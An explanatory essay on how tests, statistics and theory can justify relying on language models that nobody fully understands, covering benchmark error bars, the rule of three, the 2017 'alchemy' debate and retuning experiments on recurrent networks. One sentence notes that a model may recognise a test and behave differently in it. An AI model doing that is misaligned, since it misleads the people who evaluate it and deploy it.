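# Testing and theory in the deployment of language models that are not yet understood

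## What it means to use a language model without understanding it, and what a test can show

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text continues. It does this with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. Developers choose the general form of the function, and an automatic procedure called training sets the numbers. Chatbots and coding assistants run on language models, and people now use them for tasks such as writing software and asking about symptoms. Nobody can yet explain in full how any large model arrives at a particular answer.

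People who rely on a model therefore rely mostly on a record of tests, not on a full explanation of how it works. How much that record can justify depends on where the test cases came from, how many there were and what the testers kept the same. Most of the reasoning involved is ordinary statistics that predates the models by decades.

### How a language model is made

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the parameters, which are numbers inside the network. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023), an introduction for general readers, compares a parameter to a knob on a machine. A large model has billions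 of parameters, sometimes trillions. Nobody knows how to choose good values for them in advance, so training starts from random ones.

Each training step compares the network's predictions on some real text with the tokens that follow. The *loss* measures how bad the predictions were. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over the text. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss. In this example it is 4, the same as for a blind guess among four tokens. Lower is better for both measures, and a perplexity of 1 would mean that the model predicted every token correctly with certainty.

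Calculus then gives the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter, known as the gradient, and the training program moves each parameter a little way downhill:

new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient

This is gradient descent. Serrano and colleagues compare it to descending a mountain range at night by feeling for the steepest way down, taking a small step and feeling again. The learning rate, η, sets the length of the step. Like the number of layers in the network, it is a *hyperparameter*, a setting that the experimenter chooses before training. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, a model goes through the prediction exercise trillions of times.

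The resulting model is good at continuing text but rather poor at following instructions. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with suitable responses, and usually also on human ratings of its answers. This training adjusts the parameters in the same small steps as before, but towards a different target. Nobody at any stage writes a rule for translating French or refusing a dangerous request. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of attempts to explain trained networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

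Someone with the complete model, such as its developer, can read every parameter and record every intermediate value that the network computes on a given prompt. Quanta Magazine compares this to having a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on each neuron, and adds that the numbers still do not amount to an explanation. Running the model shows how it answers a particular prompt, but not how it would have answered if the user had worded the question differently. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty of explaining these models to the complex way in which billions of parameters interact, since the architecture, data, objective and update rule are all in plain view.

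### Three things that people call understanding

Understanding a language model can mean having a theory of why training works, knowing the mechanism inside one trained model, or knowing how a model reliably behaves. The complaint that nobody understands language models conflates these three kinds of knowledge. Any of them can exist without the others, and in 2026 they are at very different stages.

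A theory of training would start from the architecture, the data and the update rule and predict how learning will go. Simon and colleagues believe that such a theory is emerging, though they concede that everyday practice still makes little use of theory and relies largely on methods found by trial and error. Some of the theory's results are precise. On the simplest bowl-shaped loss, ½λx², where λ is the curvature, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η turns x into (1 − ηλ)x. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last one did. In real networks, when every step uses the whole dataset, the sharpest curvature climbs during training until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there. Theorists can now explain why it stops at that value, but their explanation of why it climbs covers only simplified networks.

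Other results save money on tuning. The best learning rate for a small network is usually wrong for a large one, and tuning a large one directly is expensive. Theorists analyzed infinitely wide networks and derived rules for rescaling the starting values and learning rates as a network widens, so that the best setting on a small model stays close to the best on a large one. The rules work in experiments, though the mathematics does not fully explain why they work so well at the widths developers use. A larger gap concerns the simple formula researchers use to extrapolate a large model's loss from small ones. No theory yet predicts the formula's exponents across realistic settings. Even a finished theory of this sort would describe aggregates such as the loss, and would not on its own settle whether a particular model gives sound advice about a drug dose. Researchers have disagreed publicly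 since 2017 about whether the field needs such a theory before it builds further.

Mechanistic interpretability instead studies the computations inside one trained network. One of its best-known results concerns how a small language model correctly completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". Researchers traced the answer to a few groups of components. Some detect the repeated name, some suppress it, and others copy the remaining name to the output. The researchers could check this account by altering the model's internal values and watching the answer change, which is stronger evidence than correlation alone.

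But most analyses at this level of detail cover small models, narrow tasks or synthetic benchmarks, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes. Larger models have surprised researchers. Quanta Magazine describes networks in which several separate clusters of components do the same job, and others in which the remaining parts take over when a researcher switches one off. Barez and colleagues add that most current methods for tracing such circuits explain the choice of a single token, not a whole answer, and that finding one pathway does not rule out others. They also consider it largely untested whether understanding a mechanism makes a system safer, which matters for anyone who hopes to use these tools in an audit.

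A person can know that a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 97 times in 100 without having a theory of why it does or knowing the mechanism involved. Most of what people know about large models comes from measuring outputs in this way, which Barez and colleagues call the default way to assess deep learning systems. It is fast, takes few resources, and works even when the tester has no access to the model's internals. But two models can give identical answers on every test case through different computations, one sound and the other a shortcut that happens to work on those cases. The answers alone don't show which kind of computation the tested model uses or where its accuracy will drop.

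### The vocabulary of a fair test

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as ARC Challenge, a collection of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. A score means little on its own, so researchers compare it with the score of a *baseline*, the existing method that a new one is supposed to beat. For a new translation system, the baseline might be the system already in use. The comparison is a *controlled comparison* if everything except the factor under study is equal or equally well tuned. To compare two architectures, for example, an experimenter would train both on the same text with the same amount of computation, and search equally hard for a good learning rate for each.

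Keeping test conditions equal is hard because details that look trivial can matter a great deal. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) ran several models on the same ARC Challenge questions with two common styles of prompt. One style lists the possible answers with letters and scores the model's choice of letter. The other leaves out the list and scores the probability the model assigns to the text of each answer.

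| Model | Score without the list of options | Score with lettered options |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |

Mistral's lead over Llama is about 7 points in one column and about 30 in the other, while Falcon drops to roughly the score expected from guessing among four options. Biderman and colleagues give margins of error under 3 points for all these scores, so chance does not explain the swings.

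The table also bears on *construct validity*, which is how well a test measures the ability that people say it measures. If Falcon scores 40% in one format and 26% in another, at least one score depends on how well the model handles lettered lists as well as on how much science it knows. Someone shown only the lower score might conclude that the model had learned no science.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs used to test a system and the inputs it receives in use. Serrano and colleagues give the example of a program that rates the tone of film reviews. Saying that a film "runs for a long time" is not obviously praise, but saying it about a battery-operated toothbrush is. The same program may therefore rate film reviews accurately and toothbrush reviews badly.

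### Is a two-point lead a lead?

Suppose that two models take the same test of 1,000 questions, and that model A gets 82% right and model B 80%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to treat such a result as an experiment. The 1,000 questions are a sample from a much larger pool of similar questions that the testers might have asked, and the quantity of interest is the score on the whole pool. The standard error is the typical size of the gap between sample and pool. For a share p of correct answers to n independent questions it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 1.21 percentage points for A and 1.26 for B. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is

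√(1.21² + 1.26²) ≈ 1.75 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured difference. Here it runs from −1.4 to +5.4 points. The result is compatible with a clear advantage for A and with a small one for B, so the test has not established that A is better. With independent scores, the test would need roughly 3,000 questions for the interval around a two-point lead to exclude zero.

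The scores are not really independent, though, because both models answered the same questions, and a hard question tends to be hard for both. Miller's advice is to work with the difference on each question. That difference is +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 if they agree. The share of questions on which they disagree, d, then fixes the standard error of the lead at √((d − 0.02²)/n). The same two-point lead can be weak or strong evidence, depending on d:

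| Only A right | Only B right | Standard error of the lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 164 | 144 | 1.75 points | −1.4 to +5.4 |
| 87 | 67 | 1.24 points | −0.4 to +4.4 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.77 points | +0.5 to +3.5 |

The top row shows what we would expect if the two models' results were independent. In the bottom row, the models disagree on only 60 questions, and A wins twice as many of those as B, which is fairly good evidence that A is better on questions of this type. Pairing only requires keeping the answers to individual questions, but the middle row shows that a small lead can remain inconclusive even with pairing.

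Several common habits make test results look more reliable than they are. Questions often come in groups. DROP, a test of reading comprehension, has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages, and sixteen questions about one passage carry less information than sixteen about different passages. When Miller allowed for this with results from real models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. A model's answers also vary by chance, because it normally picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities. *evalci* (2026), describing a software library for such calculations, notes that one model's score can differ between two runs by more than the published gap between two models. Averaging several answers to each question helps, but it can't remove the variance that comes from the choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial,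 a second answer to each question removes a third of the variance, and no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds.

Testers have been slow to adopt this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's 2026 finding that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) addresses another problem, which arises when many models are compared. Twenty models make 190 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold, nine or ten pairs on average would show a "significant" difference even if all twenty models were equally good.

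### Failures that have not happened yet

Averages matter less when a single failure does serious harm. In that case, a developer may run many test conversations, find no failures, and want to know what that result shows.

Let p be the true failure rate. The chance that n independent conversations all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of this satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for more than 30 trials to fellow surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or no complications. According to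 *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators also rely on it when a side effect has not appeared in any trial.

Even a low bound from this rule can allow many failures when a language model is widely used. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A test of 1,000 trials with no failures puts the failure rate below 3 in 1,000. Lowering that bound to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. If the model then holds 100 million conversations a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 means 1,000 failures a day. Pushing the bound below one failure a day would require 300 million trials without a failure, equal to three days of the model's traffic.

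All this assumes that someone would notice a failure. Checking 300,000 free-text answers by hand is impractical, so testers often use another language model to grade them. If that grader misses half of all failures, a run with no reported failures limits only the rate of failures the grader can catch, and the upper limit on the true rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

Jones and colleagues found a partial way to forecast, from a small test, the risk of harmful answers across many more queries. A query that draws a harmless answer once may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of drawing a harmful one, and it is possible to estimate that chance by sampling many answers or by reading the model's token probabilities. They did so for automatically generated requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. The highest of these chances grew in a regular way with the number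 of queries, so they fitted a line to the ten highest values, on a suitable logarithmic scale, and extended it. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. That is accurate enough to be a useful warning but rather loose for a guarantee, and a line fitted to ten points depends a good deal on chance. The method also relies on a regularity in behaviour, in the sense above, without a full account of the mechanism behind it.

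The forecast, the rule of three and the standard error all rest on the assumption that the test cases are drawn from the same distribution as the cases the model will meet in use. Jones and colleagues write this into their method as an equation between the two distributions. The assumption seldom holds exactly. Researchers usually write benchmark questions or collect them from exams, rather than sample them at random from real conversations. Trial users can supply more realistic cases, but people's habits change, and developers often alter the model after testing it. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

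More trials narrow the bound only for the kinds of cases the testers sampled, so they do not fix a mismatch of this kind. The rule of three applies separately to each subgroup. If 3,000 of the 300,000 clean trials were in Portuguese, the bound for Portuguese alone is 1 in 1,000. If none of the 300,000 was a conversation several hours long, the trials give no bound for such conversations.

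## The 2017 dispute over whether machine learning needs theory

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, won the "test of time" award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, for a paper they had written ten years earlier. Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook and had worked on neural networks since the 1980s, replied within days that the comparison was insulting and, more importantly, wrong.

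Rahimi and Recht asked mainly for better experiments, while LeCun defended the use of methods that nobody can yet explain. A person could accept both positions, although Synced (2017) reported the exchange as a fight and it can look like a quarrel between theory and practice. The harder question of when test results justify relying on an unexplained system was not the main subject of their argument.

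### The alchemy speech

Rahimi credited alchemists with some useful discoveries. But they also believed that they could turn base metals into gold and that leeches cured diseases, according to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*. In the summary given by Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), Rahimi complained that machine learning increasingly relied on tricks that work well in practice but that people understand very poorly.

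Several of his examples concerned gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains neural networks. In one, training broke down after a change in how the software rounded numbers. In two others, users of TensorFlow, Google's software for neural networks, changed only the order in which the program added numbers, and gradient descent reached a very different solution. The order can matter because a computer keeps a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum.

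Another example was a network with only two layers, on which gradient descent failed to settle at a minimum. A simple bowl-shaped loss shows how training can appear to stall far from the bottom. Suppose the bowl is steep in one direction, with curvature λ₁, and shallow in another, with curvature λ₂. The learning rate η has to stay below 2/λ₁, the stability limit for the steep direction. Each step multiplies the remaining distance in the shallow direction by 1 − ηλ₂, which is therefore always more than

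1 − 2λ₂/λ₁ = 1 − 2/κ.

The ratio κ = λ₁/λ₂ is the *condition number*. If κ is 100,000, halving the remaining distance takes at least 35,000 steps, and the loss curve looks flat for most of them.

Rahimi also spoke about batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the values inside a network to a standard average and spread within each small group of training examples. Nobody understood why it helped so much. He had meant to add that it "works amazingly well in practice", but left this out of the talk.

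He and Recht admitted this slip a few days later in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), which also made some corrections. A colleague had objected that the condition number in their two-layer example, 10²⁰, seemed high, so they lowered it to 10⁵ and saw similar behaviour. The rounding example turned out to be an ordinary software bug. The change in rounding had turned one setting of Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, from 0.999 into exactly 1, which made the program divide by zero. The example supports their request for investigation better than it supports their original point, since somebody investigated and found the cause without any theory of deep learning.

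The addendum also describes a problem with comparing training methods fairly. Practitioners adjust a network's design until gradient descent or one of its variants can train it. A new method that fits the training data faster may then do worse on new data, because people chose the network to suit the old method. An experiment that changes only the training method therefore gives the older method an advantage.

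Rahimi and Recht wanted "simple experiments" and "simple theorems". They wrote that "the most important part of rigor is better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". Their model was the experimental physicist, who isolates one cause at a time. In 2018, Rahimi and several colleagues published a follow-up paper that, according to Live Science, recommended ablation, which means deleting the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see whether the rest still works. Suppose that a translation system combines three changes and beats the baseline by four points. If removing one change eliminates the whole gain and removing either of the others makes no difference, the first may be the only one that matters. But the other two might do the same job, in which case each would look useless when removed alone.

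A report in *Science*, excerpted by MindBlog (2018), describes other proposals from the same period. Rahimi wanted researchers to break results down, since an average can rise while performance gets worse on some kinds of input. Recht recommended shrinking problems to toy versions, as physicists do. Csaba Szepesvári of DeepMind complained that a paper was more likely to be published for beating a benchmark than for helping to explain how the software works.

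Rahimi and Recht's argument comes to this:

1. Practitioners depend on techniques that they cannot explain and that sometimes fail after changes that look harmless.
2. A win on a benchmark shows that a whole system did well on that benchmark. It does not show which part was responsible, or why.
3. People now use such systems where failure matters. "If you're building photo-sharing services, alchemy is fine," Rahimi wrote, but he thought that the field had moved on to more serious things.
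4. Researchers should therefore put more effort into experiments and theorems that explain, and should offer "because it worked" only as a last resort.

### LeCun's defence of working first and explaining later

LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, took the speech as a complaint about missing theory. His argument has a historical part and a practical part:

1. Engineers have almost always built useful devices before anyone had the theory of them. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before the aerodynamics of flight.
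2. This is no accident, because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complex one only when it has practical importance.
3. A field that insists on theory discards methods that work. Researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite good results, because nobody could prove that their training would converge.
4. Researchers should therefore use whatever works best and treat the missing theory as work to be done, not as grounds for reproach.

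He wrote that using only methods with a theory is like looking for lost car keys under a street light when you dropped them somewhere else. He listed "1957-style random feature methods" among the approaches that had distracted the field, which was a dig at the prize-winners. Their paper, *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, describes a method that computes many randomly chosen functions of the input and trains only the weights that combine them. The training error can then have a single valley, so mathematicians can guarantee a solution.

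His account of the lost decade comes from a participant with a grievance, and slow computers and small datasets also held neural networks back. But if he is even partly right, the field lost a great deal by insisting on methods that came with proofs. Anyone who wants to require that language models be explained before they are used has to take that loss into account.

It is less clear that Rahimi and Recht wanted any such condition. Rahimi replied in *Response to Yann LeCun* that "math for math's sake won't help" and that the problem was teaching. He said that experts who have run thousands of experiments develop good intuitions, but they describe whole models rather than the small parts that newcomers could learn from. He agreed that alchemical methods were important because they speed up the work, and he and Recht also deny in the addendum that they were asking anyone to slow down. Ferenc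 Huszár, a machine learning researcher, wrote in *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017) that he thought LeCun made good points but had ended up arguing against claims that Rahimi never made.

I would not call the dispute empty, since LeCun still rejected the critique in May 2018.

They still disagreed about how much a good benchmark result proves by itself. LeCun's argument rebuts the view that a method needs a theory before anyone may use it, but it gives no reason to reject the request for controlled experiments, which need no theory. By 2017, other researchers had begun to run such experiments, retuning older recurrent networks to see whether newer designs beat them.

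### Steam engines and gliders

LeCun wrote that criticising machine learning for its lack of theory was like criticising James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Carnot, who founded its theory. The dates support his comparison, since Watt devised his separate condenser in 1765 and Carnot published in 1824.

But Watt made his improvement after finding the cause of a specific fault with a simple experiment, which looks much like what Rahimi and Recht were asking for. While repairing a small model of an older engine, he measured how much steam it used and worked out that most of the steam went into reheating a cylinder that cold water had just cooled. The Wright brothers did something similar in 1901. Their glider had produced much less lift than published tables predicted, so they built a small wind tunnel and compared about 200 wing shapes in it. Neither Watt nor the Wrights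 had a general theory, but they knew more than that a whole machine had worked.

Some of LeCun's other examples are less clear cases of invention preceding theory. Radio was invented before information theory but after Maxwell's equations, which predicted radio waves. Alan Turing described a general computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. Sometimes theory has come first and sometimes invention has, and a device built without one kind of theory often depends on another.

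The analogy also applies more to invention than to safe use. Steamboats carried passengers for decades while boiler explosions killed thousands of people. Engineers can build something useful before they understand it, which is a good reason to let them try. But the history of engines does not settle in LeCun's favour whether the public should rely on the result at a given moment.

### Medicines without a known mechanism

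Medicine is a closer comparison, because doctors regularly prescribe drugs without anyone knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before researchers found its mechanism. They have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for at least half a century, and it is still uncertain why it works.

A randomised controlled trial can justify such a prescription. Researchers assign patients at random to the drug or to an alternative, so that the groups differ systematically only in their treatment. If one group then does better by more than chance would explain, the drug is the likely reason, and researchers can conclude this without knowing how the drug works.

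Plausible mechanisms have often misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, a very extensive operation for breast cancer, because they thought removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials showed the theory was false. Researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting to protect them, but stopped the trial early because those people developed cancer and died at higher rates than the control group. About nine in ten drugs that entered development between 2006 and 2015 never won approval for any use.

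These cases are a reason not to demand an explanation before using a treatment, but they are at least as strong a reason not to trust a treatment because it seems to work, as doctors once trusted leeches. Some medical ethicists have concluded from them that regulators should permit opaque diagnostic software for the specific tasks on which careful studies have confirmed its accuracy, and discourage other uses. Others reply that accuracy is not enough, because a doctor may ignore or misread a correct output. They argue that studies must follow what happens to patients, as drug trials do.

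The analogy with drugs is weaker for language models because a drug stays the same. A lithium tablet sold today contains the same active substance as one from a trial decades ago, and a chemist can verify this. Developers replace or retrain language models within months, so a model tested in a two-year trial may no longer be on sale when the results are published. No laboratory test can confirm that a retrained model is the same as its predecessor in every respect that matters to a patient.

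A hospital could solve part of the problem by insisting on a frozen version, but people could still find new uses for it. Doctors also prescribe drugs for conditions outside the original trials, but a drug has a fairly short list of plausible uses, while users can ask a language model about anything. Physiologists have also long studied how human bodies resemble one another. This gives a doctor some grounds for treating a patient who is older or sicker than those in the trial, though they are often weaker than the doctor thinks.

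### Why a test may need help from a theory

The best argument for theory is that a test supports claims about cases like the ones tested, but users also bring language models other kinds of cases. Drug trials have the same problem when a patient is older and sicker than the people in the trial. To expect the same results in a different case, we need a reason to think the differences don't matter, and more tests on the original kind of case can't provide that reason.

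A little algebra makes the point. Suppose that someone tests a device on the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and that the output equals the input each time. The device may follow the rule y = x. But it may also follow

y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4),

which gives the same four results whatever the value of c. At x = 5 the extra term is 24c, which could be any number at all. Testing a hundred inputs instead of four makes the alternative rule longer but does not exclude it.

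In practice, people dismiss such rules because they know something about the device or assume that it is simple. Engineers know, for instance, that a spring stretches in proportion to the load until the load is heavy enough to deform the metal permanently. They can use theory to estimate the load beyond which results from light loads are no longer a guide.

A medical example shows what can happen without such knowledge. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated people with asthma as lower risk than others. The prediction was accurate because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. Further tests on records from the same hospitals would have confirmed it. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide who could safely go home would have denied asthmatic patients the intensive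 care that lowered their risk.

People could recognize this danger from what they knew about asthma and hospital routine, without any theory of neural networks. So the "something further" that extrapolation needs may be an understanding of where the data came from, which a mathematical account of training would not necessarily provide.

The problem is worse when someone is trying to make a system fail. Windows on Theory likens cryptography before the work of Claude Shannon, Diffie and Hellman to alchemy. A cipher could survive every attack its designers had thought of and still be broken by another. Attackers deliberately look for untested cases, so a record of passed tests offers less reassurance than it would if the system had only ordinary users.

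### Theories fail outside their range too

A defender of testing can answer that a theory, too, is known to hold only where somebody has checked it. Recht helped to produce a good example of this in machine learning.

Before deep learning, theorists had worked out when a model that fits its training examples will also do well on new ones. Leaving out constants and some smaller terms, a typical result reads

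error on new data ≤ error on training data + √(d/n),

where n is the number of training examples and d measures how flexible the type of model is. One such measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that models of that type could label in every possible way. With d = 100 and n = 10,000, the last term is 0.1, which is informative. With d = 1,000,000 and n = 50,000 it is about 4.5. Since an error rate can never exceed 1, the formula then says nothing.

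Large neural networks were in this second position, yet they did well on new data. Many theorists hoped to find a better measure of flexibility, under which the networks would count as simple. A researcher who posts as LawrenceC recounts in *the paper that killed deep learning theory* how, in 2016, Zhang, Recht and others trained standard image-recognition networks on images whose correct labels had been replaced with random ones. These labels contained nothing that could help with new images. The networks still memorised all of them on a small image collection, and on ImageNet, a much larger one, a network reached 95.2% accuracy on its training images.

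The same networks, trained in the same way, therefore generalise from real labels and memorise random ones. No measure based only on the type of network and the training procedure can explain the difference, because neither of them changed, so the explanation has to involve the data. Readers of the essay pointed out that some approaches known at the time measured complexity in other ways and could avoid this problem. LawrenceC thinks the older versions of these approaches were also seriously weakened, partly by further work in 2019.

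The experiment left the inequality true but useless for large networks, and it ended the expectation that theory of this kind would explain them. It was also very simple, the sort of experiment that Rahimi and Recht would call for a year later.

Even with a theory, someone still has to test whether it applies to the new case. But testers can use the theory to identify the conditions on which a result depends, such as the ratio of d to n, and so know where to look for failures. An unexplained regularity, such as the scaling laws that relate a model's loss to its size, can also support some extrapolation if it has held over a wide range, but it is harder to predict where it will stop holding.

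### Learning mechanics and its critics

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that a theory of machine learning is emerging and offered five lines of evidence. They draw on the same history as LeCun, arguing that steam engines and aircraft show that theory tends to follow a successful technology and then improve it. They call the theory they expect *learning mechanics*, by analogy with the branches of physics that describe motion.

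| Line of evidence | Example | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified networks that can be solved exactly | Networks with every nonlinear step removed | A general solvable model of realistic, nonlinear learning |
| Limits in which networks become simpler | Infinitely wide networks | Proof that real networks behave like approximations to such limits |
| Simple laws for aggregate measurements | Scaling laws for the loss | Explanations for many of the laws |
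| Hyperparameters whose effects can be separated | Rules for carrying a learning rate from a small network to a large one | A full account of the training methods in common use |
| Behaviour common to different networks | Image generators of different designs that turn the same random input into nearly the same picture | Agreement on how to measure similarity |

Work on the simplified networks gives an idea of what the authors mean by a mechanics. Take a two-layer network without nonlinear steps, and let s be the strength of some pattern in the data and a the strength with which the network has learned it. Under suitable starting conditions, and in suitable units of time, training follows

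da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Learning is slow when a is close to zero, then speeds up, and levels off as a approaches s. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns a pattern twice as strong in about half the time. Experiments match the prediction, and more realistic networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones.

Theorists studying infinitely wide networks first got the limit wrong and then corrected it. Suppose a network multiplies the sum of N units' contributions by 1/√N. Each parameter then needs to move only about 1/√N to change the output noticeably. As N grows, the parameters hardly move, and the network never develops new internal features. The mathematics is exact, but real networks do not behave this way. If the sum is multiplied by 1/N instead, each parameter has to move by a fixed amount, and features do develop. The rules for transferring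 learning rates came from this second approach.

Learning mechanics aims to predict averages accurately, whereas the older theory sought guarantees that would hold in the worst case. This seems a sensible trade, because those guarantees became uninformative for large networks. But even an accurate prediction of an average reveals little about rare failures. Simon and colleagues want the theory to be "humble", meaning explicit about where it stops applying, and they expect it to break down in many small or specially constructed cases. Anyone trying to extrapolate needs to know these limits.

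They concede that everyday practice makes little use of theory, and they write that the training and use of large models "remains more alchemy than science", citing Rahimi's speech in the same paragraph. They also credit much of the past decade's progress to organising research around shared benchmarks, the same competitive testing that Szepesvári wanted less of. They answer the objection that language models are far too complicated for theory by arguing that "local theories" of small pieces can be useful before anyone has a theory of the whole.

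In *Quick Paper Review*, written in late April 2026, LawrenceC found the applications weak for a paper with such a confident title. He thought theorists had mostly explained results that experimenters already knew. The rules for transferring learning rates were the notable exception, but he thought people could have found them by experiment or with a simple toy model. Engineers had also told him that academic theory of this kind had not helped them with language models. He further objected that learning mechanics does not address what a particular network has learned, so it could not be used to audit one.

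A few days later he took some of this back in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had thought of the transfer rules as one brilliant researcher's achievement, but further reading showed him that they had grown out of several years of work on wide networks. He concluded that at least one tradition in the field had made cumulative progress, with testable predictions that held up in practice. He still considered it far from established that a theory would explain why trained networks generalise, why particular architectures work or which features a network learns.

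In the discussion under his first review, he said that one line of research had arguably achieved more than all of deep learning theory. Researchers had built very small networks to study how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. The mathematics was modest, but at least one leading AI company now uses techniques derived from this work in production. Recht had recommended studying this kind of toy problem in 2018.

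## Equal tuning: recurrent networks in 2017 and optimisers in 2025

When Rahimi and Recht called in their speech for experiments that isolate one cause at a time, language modelling already had a good example. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) had tuned each of three network designs with the same automatic procedure and compared them again. The oldest design came first, although published results had put it last. Eight years later, researchers at Stanford found the same fault, unequal tuning, in claims about faster ways to train language models.

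### Three recurrent networks on equal terms

A recurrent network reads text one token at a time and carries forward a list of numbers that serves as its memory. Most neural language models worked this way until transformers replaced them. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, dates from 1997 and updates its memory roughly as follows:

new memory = f × old memory + i × new content

The network computes new values of f and i at every token, both between 0 and 1. When f is close to 1 and i is close to 0, the old memory stays almost unchanged. The recurrent highway network, from 2016, processes the memory several times for each token. The NAS cell, also from 2016, came from an automatic search through thousands of candidate designs.

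Researchers had reported lower perplexities for the two newer designs than for LSTMs of similar size. But perplexity also depends on hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the amount of *dropout*. Dropout sets randomly chosen values in the network to zero during training, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its training text. A design's inventors tune these settings repeatedly while developing it. If they then copy the baseline's score from an older paper, they are comparing a well-tuned network with one that nobody has tuned recently.

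Melis and colleagues gave every design the same total number of parameters, either 10 or 24 million. They then used a program called Google Vizier to tune the hyperparameters. It trains a network, fits a statistical model of how the score depends on the hyperparameters, and uses that model to pick the next values to try. It tuned the same six hyperparameters for each design: the learning rate, three kinds of dropout, the strength of weight decay (a slight shrinking of all parameters at every step) and the share of parameters used to represent input words. For LSTMs with several layers, it also tuned a fourth kind of dropout.

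The table gives test perplexities on Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of newspaper text.

| Design | Best earlier result at a similar size | Retuned, 10 million parameters | Retuned, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 59.6 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 63.5 | 62.2 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 | 62.7 | 59.7 |

Retuning improved the LSTM by more than 10 points and the other two designs by 3 or 4. Melis and colleagues think the highway network gained less because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly. They call this extra tuning nearly unavoidable when people develop a new model. Even the LSTM with 10 million parameters beat the highway network with 24 million.

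Their results on Wikitext-2, which is about twice as large as Penn Treebank, show how copied settings can produce a false ranking. A one-layer LSTM with 24 million parameters scored 76.3 with the settings that suited Penn Treebank, worse than the highway network's 75.6 and the NAS cell's 69.8, both after tuning on Wikitext-2. When the LSTM was also tuned on Wikitext-2, it scored 65.9 and beat both. Earlier researchers had generally reused their Penn Treebank settings on this dataset.

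### Noise between identical runs

Training the same network twice with the same settings gives two different scores. This happens partly because the software adds numbers in an unpredictable order, which changes the rounding, as in Rahimi's TensorFlow examples. Each run also starts from random parameters set by a *seed*, the number that initialises the random number generator. Scores also depend on the texts used for scoring, which are only samples of the language.

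To measure the first two effects, Melis and colleagues took the best settings and retrained the networks from scratch with various seeds. The variation was equivalent to about 0.4 points of perplexity on Penn Treebank and 0.5 on Wikitext-2. Repeating a run with the same seed, so that only rounding differed, produced almost as much variation. The standard formulas for sampling error did not apply to the third effect, because sentences from one continuous text are not independent. The team instead compared each network's score on the text used for tuning with its score on the final test text, and found that the gap hardly varied.

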